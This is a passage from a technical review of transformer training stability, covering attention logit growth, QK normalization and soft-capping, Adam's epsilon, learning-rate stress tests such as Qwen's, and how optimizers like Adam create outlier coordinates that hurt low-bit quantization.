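The evidence suggests that growing query-key products cause both divergence and low entropy, and that low entropy is harmful in some forms and harmless in others. Zhai and colleagues list the missing causal link as a limitation of their work.

One experiment suddenly multiplied all the attention logits of a vision transformer by ten partway through training. When this was done at epoch 10, during warm-up, attention entropy dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, entropy dropped less, and the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. Only the early intervention pushed the curvature of the loss past the point at which Adam's steps overshoot. Changing the logits in the other direction, so that attention became more even, hurt accuracy without destabilizing the run, so the disruption alone did not cause the instability.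 But multiplying the logits by ten also makes them ten times more sensitive to every weight update, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of low entropy from that of greater sensitivity.

*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) makes a clearer case that entropy collapse causes training problems, because the collapse exists before training starts. If the initial query and key weights are large enough, each token attends to only a few others, determined by the random initialization. A one-layer model that started this way failed to learn effectively. The theory also implies that the residual stream cannot prevent this collapse.

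The best evidence that the query-key weights are responsible comes from a pair of GPT-2-sized runs in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026). The runs used the same data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and differed only in that one had a cap on its query-key weights. Their gradient norms matched, at 0.4 to 0.5, until about step 56,000. The uncapped run's gradient norm then rose to 52 by step 64,000 and 886 by step 80,000, when its loss started to rise slowly. By step 120,000 its gradient norm was about 800 million and its loss was 5.18, while the capped run's loss stayed between 3.0 and 3.1. This is only one pair of runs at one model size.

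Low entropy can also be harmless. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) tracked 15 statistics in vision transformers that trained successfully and in ones that crashed. Some models kept training normally with attention entropy near zero, because each token attended almost entirely to itself. In the crashes, entropy was also near zero, but many tokens concentrated their attention on the same few tokens. The rank of the attention matrix distinguishes these cases, whereas entropy measures only how concentrated each token's attention is. The rank is high if every token attends to a different target and 1 if all tokens attend to the same one.

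Qi and colleagues call the first case benign collapse and the second malignant. In the malignant case, the spectral norm of the query-key product rose suddenly to around 200,000 as the loss diverged. Their account partly conflicts with that of Zhai and colleagues, who describe attention as staying high-rank during entropy collapse. The two groups may have observed different failures.

Anson and Aitchison question whether the size of the logits matters as much as how fast they change. In a 1-billion-parameter model with a very high learning rate, reducing the learning rate of only the query and key weights stabilized training completely, with no limit on the logits. Their full method, QuacK, lowers the query learning rate as the key weights grow, and the key learning rate as the query weights grow. It also kept the maximum logit under control, so the experiment does not show whether the instability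 came from the logits' size or how fast they changed. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps.

Instability can also arise outside attention. *Deeper Inside Deep ViT* (2025) reports that versions of ViT-22B with at most 86 million parameters remained unstable despite QK normalization. They trained reliably only after several more changes, including normalizing the output of the feed-forward block.

### What each remedy limits

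A third remedy, logit soft-capping, acts on the logits themselves. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of open Google models, gives the formula

z ← c · tanh(z/c)

with c = 50 in the attention layers and c = 30 for the output logits. Small logits pass almost unchanged, and no logit can exceed c in magnitude.

| Remedy | What it limits | What can still grow | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | The length of queries and keys, and so the logits for given gains | The learned gains | Almost 10% of training speed in OLMoE; remains in the finished model |
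| Soft-capping | The logits, to ±50 in Gemma 2 | Queries, keys and their weights | An extra operation inside the attention program; weak gradients beyond the cap |
| σReparam | How fast each matrix's spectral norm changes | The learned scale γ | No extra time per step in speech recognition, 29% in translation; none after training |

Soft-capping prevents overflow and runaway growth but not saturation. A cap of 50 still allows two logits to differ by 100, which leaves the softmax with no usable gradient. The tanh also shrinks the gradient, passing only about 1% of it at a raw logit of 150.

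QK normalization bounds the logits more tightly. Without learned gains, a head of width 128 produces logits between about −11.3 and 11.3, so the largest possible gap is about 22.6. Sharp attention among 8,192 tokens needs a gap of only about 14, so it remains possible. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) proposes combining normalization with soft-capping, on the reasoning that normalization controls the vectors while soft-capping controls the softmax's sensitivity to large logits.

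QK normalization does not suit multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by never computing full keys during inference and so leaves none to normalize. QK-Clip avoids this problem by shrinking the weights instead. On ordinary attention, the two methods can perform almost identically. In four comparisons in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), which studies collapse in low-precision attention, clipping ended within 0.007 nats of QK normalization, and no run with either method collapsed.

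### Adoption in language models

QK normalization has become common in open models. OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 use it, and in Gemma 3 it replaced Gemma 2's soft-capping. Most current implementations use RMSNorm rather than LayerNorm.

The evidence behind these decisions varies. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open mixture-of-experts model, describes a direct comparison in which normalization prevented a large gradient spike and slightly improved the loss. The team accepted slower training in return. *PLaMo-100B* (2024), the report on a 100-billion-parameter Japanese model, cites the results of Wortsman and colleagues as the reason for adopting normalization. The run was stable, but the team could not say whether it would have been stable without normalization. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) reports no loss spikes in the 3,519 pretraining steps of a 42-million-parameter model with QK normalization,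 but this is weak evidence because there was no matching run without it. Some teams therefore use QK normalization as a precaution, and its effect on any one successful run is hard to establish.

### Normalizing only the keys

Normalizing both queries and keys may also remove something useful, because it forces all tokens in a head to attend with the same sharpness. The length of a query sets how sharply its token attends, while a longer key attracts or repels every query more strongly. Govindarajan and colleagues therefore normalize only the keys, which stops query and key growth from reinforcing each other but still lets sharpness vary between tokens. Each logit can then be no larger than the length of its query.

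That length has no limit in principle, but it stabilized by itself in their larger vision transformers. With standard attention, their base and large models crashed under a common training recipe. Normalizing only the keys gave 79.7% and 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.0% and 72.5% for full QK normalization. In a tiny model that was stable without normalization, accuracy was 73.4% with keys-only normalization, 72.7% with queries-only, 72.6% with standard attention, and 71.6% with the ViT-22B version of QK normalization. Which side is normalized matters, then. The evidence for language is more limited because the largest model had 151 million parameters and the gains in perplexity were small.

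### When the learned gains grow instead

Most versions of QK normalization multiply the normalized vectors by learned gains, which can bring the original problem back. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, which describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Without normalization, their attention scales grew until the gradient norm and the loss jumped. With normalization and learned gains, they found the problem by logging the gains, which kept growing in one layer while the loss stayed almost flat. The gradient norm rose only later.

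They suspect a feedback loop. Concentrated attention adds more to the residual stream than spread-out attention, which averages many value vectors that partly cancel. If the larger contribution lowers the loss, training sharpens attention further. Normalizing the attention output stopped the growth but reduced accuracy in short tests.

The released model uses a single coefficient per head, instead of learned gains, to set the scale of that head's logits, and weight decay pulls the coefficient toward zero. In the first stage of training the regression models, BF16 still drove the average coefficient in one layer to about 30 times its FP16 value and made predictions worse, so the team trained that stage in FP16.

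## 2023: reproducing large-scale instabilities in small models

Researchers first noticed attention logit growth and diverging output logits in large models that few groups could afford to train once, let alone retrain with one thing changed. In September 2023, Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that much smaller models fail in the same two ways when the learning rate is high enough. Part of the idea came from Justin Gilmer, whose investigations had led to QK normalization in ViT-22B. He proposed plotting loss against learning rate for several model sizes and ran the first experiments that reproduced logit growth in small models.

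### A high learning rate in place of a large model

The models resembled GPT-2 and ranged from a few million parameters to 4.8 billion, with width, depth and the number of heads growing together. Each standard run lasted 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate rose to a peak over the first 5,000 steps and then decayed. For each size, the team tried seven peak rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, spaced roughly threefold apart.

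They condensed the seven results into one number, learning-rate sensitivity:

S = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at peak rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ* is the best loss at any of the rates. The minimum caps each run's loss at ℓ₀, which keeps a run that diverges from dominating the average. With the paper's 32,101-entry vocabulary, uniform guessing gives a loss of about 10.4. If ℓ₀ has that value, a model that reaches a loss of 3.0 at five of seven rates and hits the cap at the other two has a sensitivity of about 2.1.

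The number can mislead by itself, because a model that learns nothing at any learning rate scores zero, the best possible value. It also isn't comparable across changes to the model or optimizer that alter what a given learning rate means. Wortsman and colleagues therefore recommend reading it alongside the full curves. *LayerRoPE* (2026) uses it to show that an architectural change makes models less dependent on a well-chosen learning rate.

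Without QK normalization, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. The same failure, with the same growth in attention logits, appeared in two models whose sizes differed about a thousandfold. With QK normalization, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3. Normalization widened the range of usable learning rates, but larger models were still more sensitive to the choice of learning rate.

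In *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves*, Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2026) describe a property that helps explain the wider range. If a normalization step follows, scaling up the query or key weights doesn't change the loss, but it flattens the loss surface. Doubling the weights cuts the curvature with respect to them to a quarter. Large steps that increase the weights therefore make later steps safer, whereas without normalization they increase the logits.

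The output logits diverged too. In a 2.4-million-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.1, they became very negative toward the end of training, much later than attention logits usually cause instability. Without weight decay, this happened at every model size. Z-loss, PaLM's penalty on the overall level of the output logits, prevented the divergence, as did weight decay in the larger models.

The same remedies worked in both small and large models. This is better evidence that the small models had reproduced the original failures than similar symptoms alone, which could have had different causes.

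### What the other settings change

Once the models had QK normalization and z-loss, most other settings made little difference to which learning rates were stable, but they affected how much a poor choice of rate raised the loss. A longer warm-up helped, especially in larger models, which were unstable at a learning rate of 0.3 without it. Adding layers raised sensitivity to the learning rate faster than adding width. Halving or doubling the number of training steps hardly mattered.

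Weight decay mattered because common implementations of AdamW multiply the decay coefficient by the learning rate. With a coefficient of 0.1, the weights shrink by 0.003% per step at a learning rate of 0.0003 but by 3% at a rate of 0.3, so changing the learning rate also changes the amount of decay. Wortsman and colleagues made decay independent of the learning rate, as the inventors of AdamW had recommended, and sensitivity to the learning rate fell.

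They also tested muP (maximal update parametrization), a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as a model gets wider. It is meant to keep the best learning rate constant, so that a team can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. In their tests, muP kept the best rate constant but neither improved the loss nor reduced sensitivity to the learning rate, and the models still needed QK normalization at high rates. They add that this sensitivity matters less in practice if the best rate stays constant.

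Later work supports keeping the two tools separate. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) found that the highest stable learning rate fell faster than 1/width in models without QK normalization, and roughly as 1/√width in models with it. Making a model 16 times as wide would therefore divide that rate by more than 16 without QK normalization, and by about 4 with it. In a follow-up by an overlapping team, *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They found that ordinary initialization with a separate learning rate for each type of layer could keep the best rate constant, as muP can, and that it reached a lower loss than muP.

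### Forecasting a divergence

To see whether they could predict failures as well as reproduce known ones, Wortsman and colleagues recorded the maximum attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000, for models of different sizes without QK normalization. Much earlier in training, the statistic was uninformative, and much later, the unstable runs had already diverged.

Every run whose maximum logit exceeded about 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, the team then fitted a quadratic curve to the maximum logit as a function of model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, all the models so far had stayed below the limit, but the curve predicted that the next one, with 4.8 billion parameters, would exceed it. They trained that model and it diverged, with a maximum logit close to the predicted value.

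This was a real forecast, since the experiment came after the prediction and could have contradicted it. But it was a single forecast for a model only one size larger than those in the data, and the limit came from the same family of models. That limit does not carry over unchanged to other settings. For example, the 540-million-parameter runs with noisy data became unstable at much smaller maximum logits.

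The team also wanted to know whether they could have found the limit without watching runs fail. They took a 10-million-parameter model and rescaled its queries and keys so that the maximum logit stayed near a chosen value κ:

g(z) = √κ · z / √(mean of z²)

The loss began to worsen at a κ of around 1,000. By 10,000, the model predicted worse than one with no attention or feed-forward blocks, which predicts from only the current token. Large logits can therefore ruin learning in an otherwise healthy model, and an experiment that takes little compute gives a rough estimate of the size at which they become harmful.

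In another test relevant to the dispute over entropy collapse, the team replaced the softmax with pointwise attention, which squares positive logits, sets negative ones to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. The logits still grew and training still failed, so softmax saturation cannot be what starts the growth, though it can make the problem worse.

### A failure nobody had reported

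With the same approach, the team also found a problem they had not specifically looked for. They plotted the root mean square (RMS) of the gradient in the first feed-forward layer, which fell as either model size or learning rate increased. At the largest size and highest learning rate, it reached about 10⁻⁸, the usual value of ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator.

When gradients are much larger than ε, their size cancels out of Adam's update and the constant has no effect. When they are not, the updates shrink. For a steady gradient, the update before multiplication by the learning rate is:

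| Gradient size | Update with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Update with ε = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Weight decay, meanwhile, continues at full strength, so a layer can collapse. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and kept the gradients from shrinking as much, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge.

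The gradients probably shrink because of the final normalization layer, which divides the residual stream by its RMS in the forward pass and divides the gradient by the same number in the backward pass. If the residual stream after the last block becomes ten times as large, every block receives a gradient about a tenth as large.

At ordinary settings, this problem matters more for some models than for others. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) reports similar perplexity for every ε tested between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵. Everett and colleagues, however, got significantly better results by countering the problem, which they call epsilon underflow. One of their remedies, Adam-atan2, replaces the division with an arctangent function that needs no ε.

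Two open-model teams also chose smaller values of ε. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes a change from 10⁻⁵, the default in some training software, to 10⁻⁸, after which the gradient norm settled sooner and the loss fell faster. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained with an ε of 10⁻¹⁶. Its team measured gradients in models of 390,000 to 400 million parameters and found that the loss worsened rapidly once ε came close to the gradient RMS. Reducing ε below that point made almost no difference. The LongCat team credits the OLMo 2 team with showing that ε matters, so engineers may well have reached small values without the 2023 forecast.

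### Where learning rate and scale part ways

Raising a small model's learning rate does not reproduce every effect of size. In the 2023 experiments, the RMS of a block's output was roughly the same in small and large models but increased with the learning rate. A small model at an extreme rate can therefore have a larger residual stream than a large model at a normal rate, and a remedy that helps the small model may be unnecessary in the large one. Conversely, if a failure depends on depth, data or the length of the run, the small model may not show it, and a remedy the large model needs could seem unnecessary.

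Some researchers therefore imitate scale by changing a different setting. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) raises ε in small models so that their gradients are small relative to ε, as they are in models too large for the study's budget. With a single fixed ε, the features and the router both learned less.

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies architectures that replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Its stability test applied three pressures at once, combining 64 layers, 512 experts and ten times the reference learning rate. The model had 230 billion parameters, which makes it a small-scale proxy only by 2026 standards. In the version that mixes the streams through a constrained matrix, the gradient norm spiked to about 1.9 million, while two simpler versions without mixing stayed stable. Activation measurements traced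 one early burst to a feed-forward block, which turned an input with an RMS of 0.29 into an output of about 23,000. In another case, the mixing matrix amplified large values because its rows, which should each have summed to 1, summed to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The paper acknowledges that the test cannot show which of the three pressures was responsible.

Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence and left sudden loss spikes to other work, which has its own body of theory about them. Their results alone do not show that training a small model at a high learning rate can predict spikes in a large one.

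### Stress-testing Qwen3.8-Next

Alibaba's Qwen Team nevertheless used the method to count spikes. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026), published in August, cites the 2023 paper as the basis for its stress tests. The team was switching the optimizer from AdamW to Muon and, at the same time, replacing the ordinary residual stream with a gated residual that has four parallel branches. Each block reads the branches through a gate that multiplies every coordinate by a number between 0 and 1.

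The test model had 28 layers and 25 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token. The team held the learning rate constant at two or four times its optimal value, because a long production run spends many more steps near its peak rate than a short experiment does. A step counted as a spike if the loss exceeded its median over a 201-step window by more than 0.1. To pass, the new recipe had to be at least as stable as the previous one, which had already worked at full scale. This comparison is sensible because nobody knows how many spikes at four times the optimal rate would indicate instability in a normal run.

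At twice the optimal learning rate, the old recipe spiked 4.3 times per 10,000 steps, against 0.2 for Muon with or without the gated residual. At four times the optimal rate, the old recipe spiked 183 times per 10,000 steps, while Muon with the gated residual did not spike, and the gradient norm never crossed the clipping threshold in either Muon run. Comparing the optimizers requires some caution, because a learning rate does not mean the same thing in Muon as in AdamW. Using multiples of the optimal rate reduces this problem but may not remove it.

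A separate experiment isolated the gate. The team kept AdamW, the architecture and the order of the data fixed, set the rate to three times its optimum, and switched on only GatedNorm, the gating operation on which the gated residual builds:

GatedNorm(x) = n ⊙ σ(W₂ SiLU(W₁n)), where n = RMSNorm(x)

The sigmoid function σ keeps each gate value between 0 and 1. Spikes fell from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps, and crossings of the clipping threshold fell from 256 to 20. The activation statistics suggest that smaller activations explain the improvement. Without the gate, the largest activations grew almost in proportion to the learning rate, and spikes increased much faster. With the gate, the largest activations were smaller at three times the optimal learning rate than they were without it at the optimal rate. The team concludes that training at high learning rates requires a way to rescale activations,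 and that a network without a gate does this by growing outliers, which leave it fragile.

The full model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion parameters, not counting 51 billion in lookup tables. Its training run had no loss spikes and needed neither QK-Clip nor a limit on SwiGLU activations. There was no complete run of the old architecture for comparison, but the team trained three versions on the same first 276 billion tokens, all with Muon at the production learning rate. The 99.9th percentile of the gradient norm was 0.298 for the old architecture, 0.071 with the gated residual added, and 0.066 for the final design. Only the old architecture crossed the clipping threshold. The gate's benefit therefore carried over from the stress test to normal settings and a larger model.

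Because training was more stable, the team also tried more aggressive settings. They refitted their rules for choosing the learning rate and batch size, then compared the result with the Qwen3.5 settings on a 156-billion-parameter model. The new learning rate was 2.6 times as high and the batch twice as large. After the same 419 billion tokens, the new settings gave a loss 0.0078 lower and an average score of 60.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the Qwen3.5 settings. The larger batch accounts for some of that gain, and each score comes from a single evaluation.

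## 2023–2026: the optimizer as a source of outlier coordinates

In the Qwen Team's stress tests, a network without gates grew larger outliers at higher learning rates, so the size of the outliers depends partly on how the optimizer moves the weights. Three researchers at Anthropic had already suspected the optimizer in March 2023, while trying to explain why outliers sit at single coordinates when the mathematics of the transformer gives no coordinate a special role.

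### Why single coordinates are surprising

Blocks read from the residual stream and write to it through matrices. Suppose R is a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. Rotate the stream from x to Rx, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, and replace every matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ. Each block then receives

(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

exactly as before. As long as the normalization treats all coordinates alike, the model makes the same predictions, although each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones.

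A representation has a privileged basis if its individual coordinates behave differently from random directions. If the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, a strong feature should point in a random direction and spread thinly over all of them. The outlier dimensions Dettmers and colleagues found are a clear example of a privileged basis, and they prompted Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, to look for what makes the coordinates differ from other directions.

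They chose kurtosis as their test because it does not depend on an arbitrary threshold for what counts as large. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of one token's vector should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose a vector has 1,000 coordinates, with 999 drawn from a bell curve with variance 1 and one equal to 60. The mean square is (999 + 3,600)/1,000, or about 4.6, and the mean fourth power is about (2,997 + 12,960,000)/1,000, or 12,963, so the kurtosis is about 12,963/4.6², or 613. A random rotation spreads the 60 over all the coordinates, typically about 1.9 in each, and brings the kurtosis back to about 3 without changing the vector's length.

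A kurtosis well above 3 reveals a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because the features themselves might be normally distributed.

### Ruling out other causes

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude, and the kurtosis was far above 3.

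The team first suspected LayerNorm, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale for the whole vector. The model trained equally well, but its outliers were as extreme as before or slightly more extreme.

Another possibility was rounding. Floating-point arithmetic loses small numbers when it adds them to large ones, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the team applied random rotations to the finished model. The rotations changed its loss, about 3.02 nats, much less than changing the random seed did, so the finished model did not depend on its particular coordinates, even in finite precision.

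Rounding could still have mattered during training, so the team trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. The first applied the same rotation whenever a block read from the stream and reversed it whenever a block wrote back. The stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3, but in the rotated coordinates, where the blocks computed, the outliers were as extreme as in the ordinary model. The second model used a different rotation for each read and write. Its stream also had a kurtosis of 3, and the coordinates inside its blocks had only slight outliers, mostly in early layers. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original.

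Outliers were therefore a side effect of training that the model did not need, and they became large only when many layers shared the same coordinates. The main remaining suspected cause was Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. On its first step, Adam moves each weight by the learning rate in the direction opposite to its gradient, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient for two weights is (10, 1), Adam changes both equally, at 45 degrees to the axes, while simple gradient descent moves along the gradient. If the coordinates were rotated so that the first axis lay along the gradient, Adam would move along it too. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion provisional because some other mechanism might have been involved.

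### Training without Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no preferred coordinates, so training the same model with SGD and with Adam directly tests whether the optimizer causes outlier coordinates. In a 2024 experiment with a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the activations rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD plus momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

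Kaul, Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison at Huawei with 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models in *From Attention to Activation* (2024). Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 71 with RMSProp, which keeps Adam's average of squared gradients but not its momentum. It was 5.0 for SGD with momentum and 3.2 for SGD without. The SGD runs lasted eight times as long, and the one with momentum reached a perplexity of 25.3, slightly better than Adam's 26.6. A model can therefore perform well without outliers, but SGD is far too slow to be a practical way of avoiding them.

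*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) offers an explanation of how Adam makes the largest values grow. As the residual vector of the token that attracts most attention gets longer, the gradient that lengthens it gets weaker, so growth should slow under SGD. Adam rescales the weakening gradient into steps of constant size, and in a simulation the value grew linearly.

### Changing the coordinates Adam works in

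If Adam causes outliers by rescaling gradients coordinate by coordinate, rescaling them in different coordinates should reduce the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested this with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates computed from the gradients. Outliers shrank considerably, as they did with a rotated version of Adafactor, another optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient separately.

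The architecture also mattered. He et al. designed a block without the usual normalization layers. It keeps training stable by scaling down what each block adds and by normalizing queries and keys. In 7-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard block but peaked below 10 with the new one, at the same loss. They average each coordinate over many tokens before computing kurtosis, so their values start at 1 and are not comparable with the other figures here. They concluded that extreme outliers come from combining normalization before each block with an optimizer that rescales every weight separately.

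The effect on 8-bit models was large. With AdamW and the standard block, converting a 125-million-parameter model to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 15.40 to 59.0. With SOAP, perplexity rose only from 14.80 to 16.43, and with both SOAP and the new block, it rose from 14.71 to 14.87.

He et al. also found that a larger ε, which weakens Adam's rescaling, reduces outliers. This conflicts with other teams' reasons for making ε very small. In the 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ brought peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed learning significantly.

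Kaul and colleagues took a more direct route with OrthoAdam, which gives each group of weights a fixed random rotation Q. It rotates the gradient g to Qg, computes Adam's averages and the resulting step s in those coordinates, and rotates the step back to Qᵀs before applying it. They combined this with a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. The kurtosis of their 130-million-parameter models shows what each change did:

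| Softmax | Optimizer | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Modified | Adam | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| Standard | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Modified | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Kaul and colleagues argue that outliers and attention to the first token are unrelated problems with separate solutions. The GPT-2 results partly support this claim, since OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers on tokens after the first. But in the Llama 2 model, OrthoAdam alone had no effect.

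OrthoAdam also needs a normalization layer with a single scale to prevent outliers. In shorter GPT-2 runs with the modified softmax, OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3 with a single scale and 381 with a separate scale for each coordinate. Adam with a single scale gave 140. Either Adam or separate scales can therefore be enough to produce outliers. The Anthropic experiment removed the separate scales but kept Adam, so it showed that outliers do not require separate scales, but not that separate scales are harmless without Adam.

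With all the changes, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a kurtosis of about 3 and nearly the same perplexity as the ordinary model. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised its perplexity from 13.3 to 13.6, and the ordinary model's from 13.4 to 3,578.

### Outlier-safe pre-training

Rotating every gradient adds computation, and SOAP and Shampoo need much more memory than Adam. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, instead used Muon, which transforms each weight matrix's update as a whole and ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed. They kept Adam for the embeddings, where Muon requires much more computation. To prevent the embeddings from introducing outliers, they added a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the output layer. Both can be merged into neighboring weights after training. They also gave each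 normalization layer a single scale.

The 1.4-billion-parameter models in this table were each trained on 100 billion tokens. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks. The 4-bit scores are for models whose weights, activations, and stored keys and values all use 4 bits.

| Setup | Excess kurtosis | Score at 16 bits | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
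| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| The same, with the embedding matrices | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| The same, with single-scale normalization instead | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| The same, with both | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Changing the optimizer alone was again not enough to prevent outliers. When it was combined with both other changes, no outliers appeared even over a trillion tokens of training, and the model's 4-bit score was 35.7, against 26.5 for an Adam model trained for equally long. Attention heads still concentrated on the first token, so this pattern does not require outliers.

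A remedy that takes less compute is to rotate the model after training. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same symmetry that puzzled the Anthropic team to spread outliers over many coordinates without changing the model's output. When Park and colleagues applied it, the 4-bit perplexity of their Adam model fell from about 14,500 to 16.6, and that of the outlier-safe model fell from 45.9 to 14.4. Preventing outliers during training still helped, but much less than it did without QuaRot.

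Fewer outliers do not guarantee an easier conversion to 4 bits either. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) used up to six optimizers to train models to the same loss, then converted the models' weights and inputs to 4 bits. Muon's models had the lowest ratio of largest to median activation and Shampoo's the highest. But at 1.5 billion parameters, the Shampoo model scored 63.9 on average after conversion, AdamW 62.5 and Muon 47.8. Vlassis and colleagues explain that outlier statistics capture the rounding error a layer adds, but not how later layers amplify errors from earlier ones. Kurtosis predicted the results no better, so although it is a good test for a privileged basis, it is an unreliable guide to compression across optimizers.

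Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) found in *S2D* that switching an AdamW-trained vision model to Muon for fine-tuning left most of its outliers in place. They traced the largest activations to a few dominant singular values in the weight matrices, and substantially reduced the outliers by penalizing only those values during fine-tuning.

### How weight decay limits the growth

None of this explains why a particular coordinate becomes an outlier or when it stops growing. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tracked the coordinates with the largest values at the token that attracts the most attention. In Pythia-410M, the top three coordinates were entirely different for each of three random seeds, so the seed determines which coordinates become outliers, as the symmetry would suggest. In the main run, the eventual top three were already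 the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of that token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000.

Weight decay opposes their growth. McClendon and colleagues compare its coefficient λ with

G = −⟨w, g⟩ / ‖w‖²

where w stands for the weights that write to a coordinate and g for their gradient. G is the rate at which training would enlarge those weights, relative to their size, and they grow when it exceeds λ. Calculated from the raw gradient, G was around 0.0001 in Pythia, far below the λ of 0.01, so the large coordinates should have been shrinking. After Adam's rescaling, G was above λ for the large coordinates and near zero for randomly chosen ones. Adam therefore helps sustain outliers as well as create them.

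In a 51-million-parameter model, the team restarted training near the peak with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the normal declining schedule. Across runs with different weight-decay coefficients λ, the peak size of the largest activation varied roughly as 1/√λ, so four times as much decay would roughly halve it. The later decline is harder to explain, because at the usual setting the weights writing to the largest coordinate kept growing while its value fell. The team varied weight decay only in this small model.

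### What later work took from the Anthropic note

Elhage and colleagues started from a result in quantization research. They asked why outlier coordinates appear, introduced a test for them, and suspected that the optimizer was the cause. They were trying to understand transformers and did not propose a better optimizer. Their note was the main motivation for the SGD experiment with children's stories, which tested their suspicion directly.

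The note influenced later methods to varying degrees. Park and colleagues relied on it most, describing Muon's purpose as eliminating privileged bases. They cite the note for the concept of a privileged basis and cite it with three later works for the view that optimizers like Adam are the main cause of outliers. A paper by He and colleagues cites it for an earlier kurtosis measure, for the finding that changing the normalization layer does not remove outliers, and for the effect of random rotations. Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam closely resembles the note's rotation experiments, but they cite the note only for ruling out numerical precision as a cause, and they base their case against Adam on their own SGD runs. *QuaRot* credits the rotation symmetry to earlier work on compressing models by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices.

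Later authors also differ in how confidently they state the conclusion. Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 survey of interpretability presents the optimizer's role as a hypothesis. McClendon and colleagues write that the note attributes the alignment to Adam, which is firmer than the note's own wording.

The note also bears on the interpretability question of whether single coordinates mean anything. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* as a reason to doubt that coordinates are arbitrary. They matched each coordinate of one language model with the most similar coordinate of another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in all 12 pairs of models.

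## 2023–2026: how attention sinks and massive activations form

The most extreme values in a language model's residual stream usually occur at the token that attracts the most attention. Researchers call this token an attention sink and the extreme values massive activations. The Adam optimizer helps explain why large values gather in single coordinates, but not why one token, usually the first, gets so much attention regardless of its meaning.

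### A head that has to attend to something

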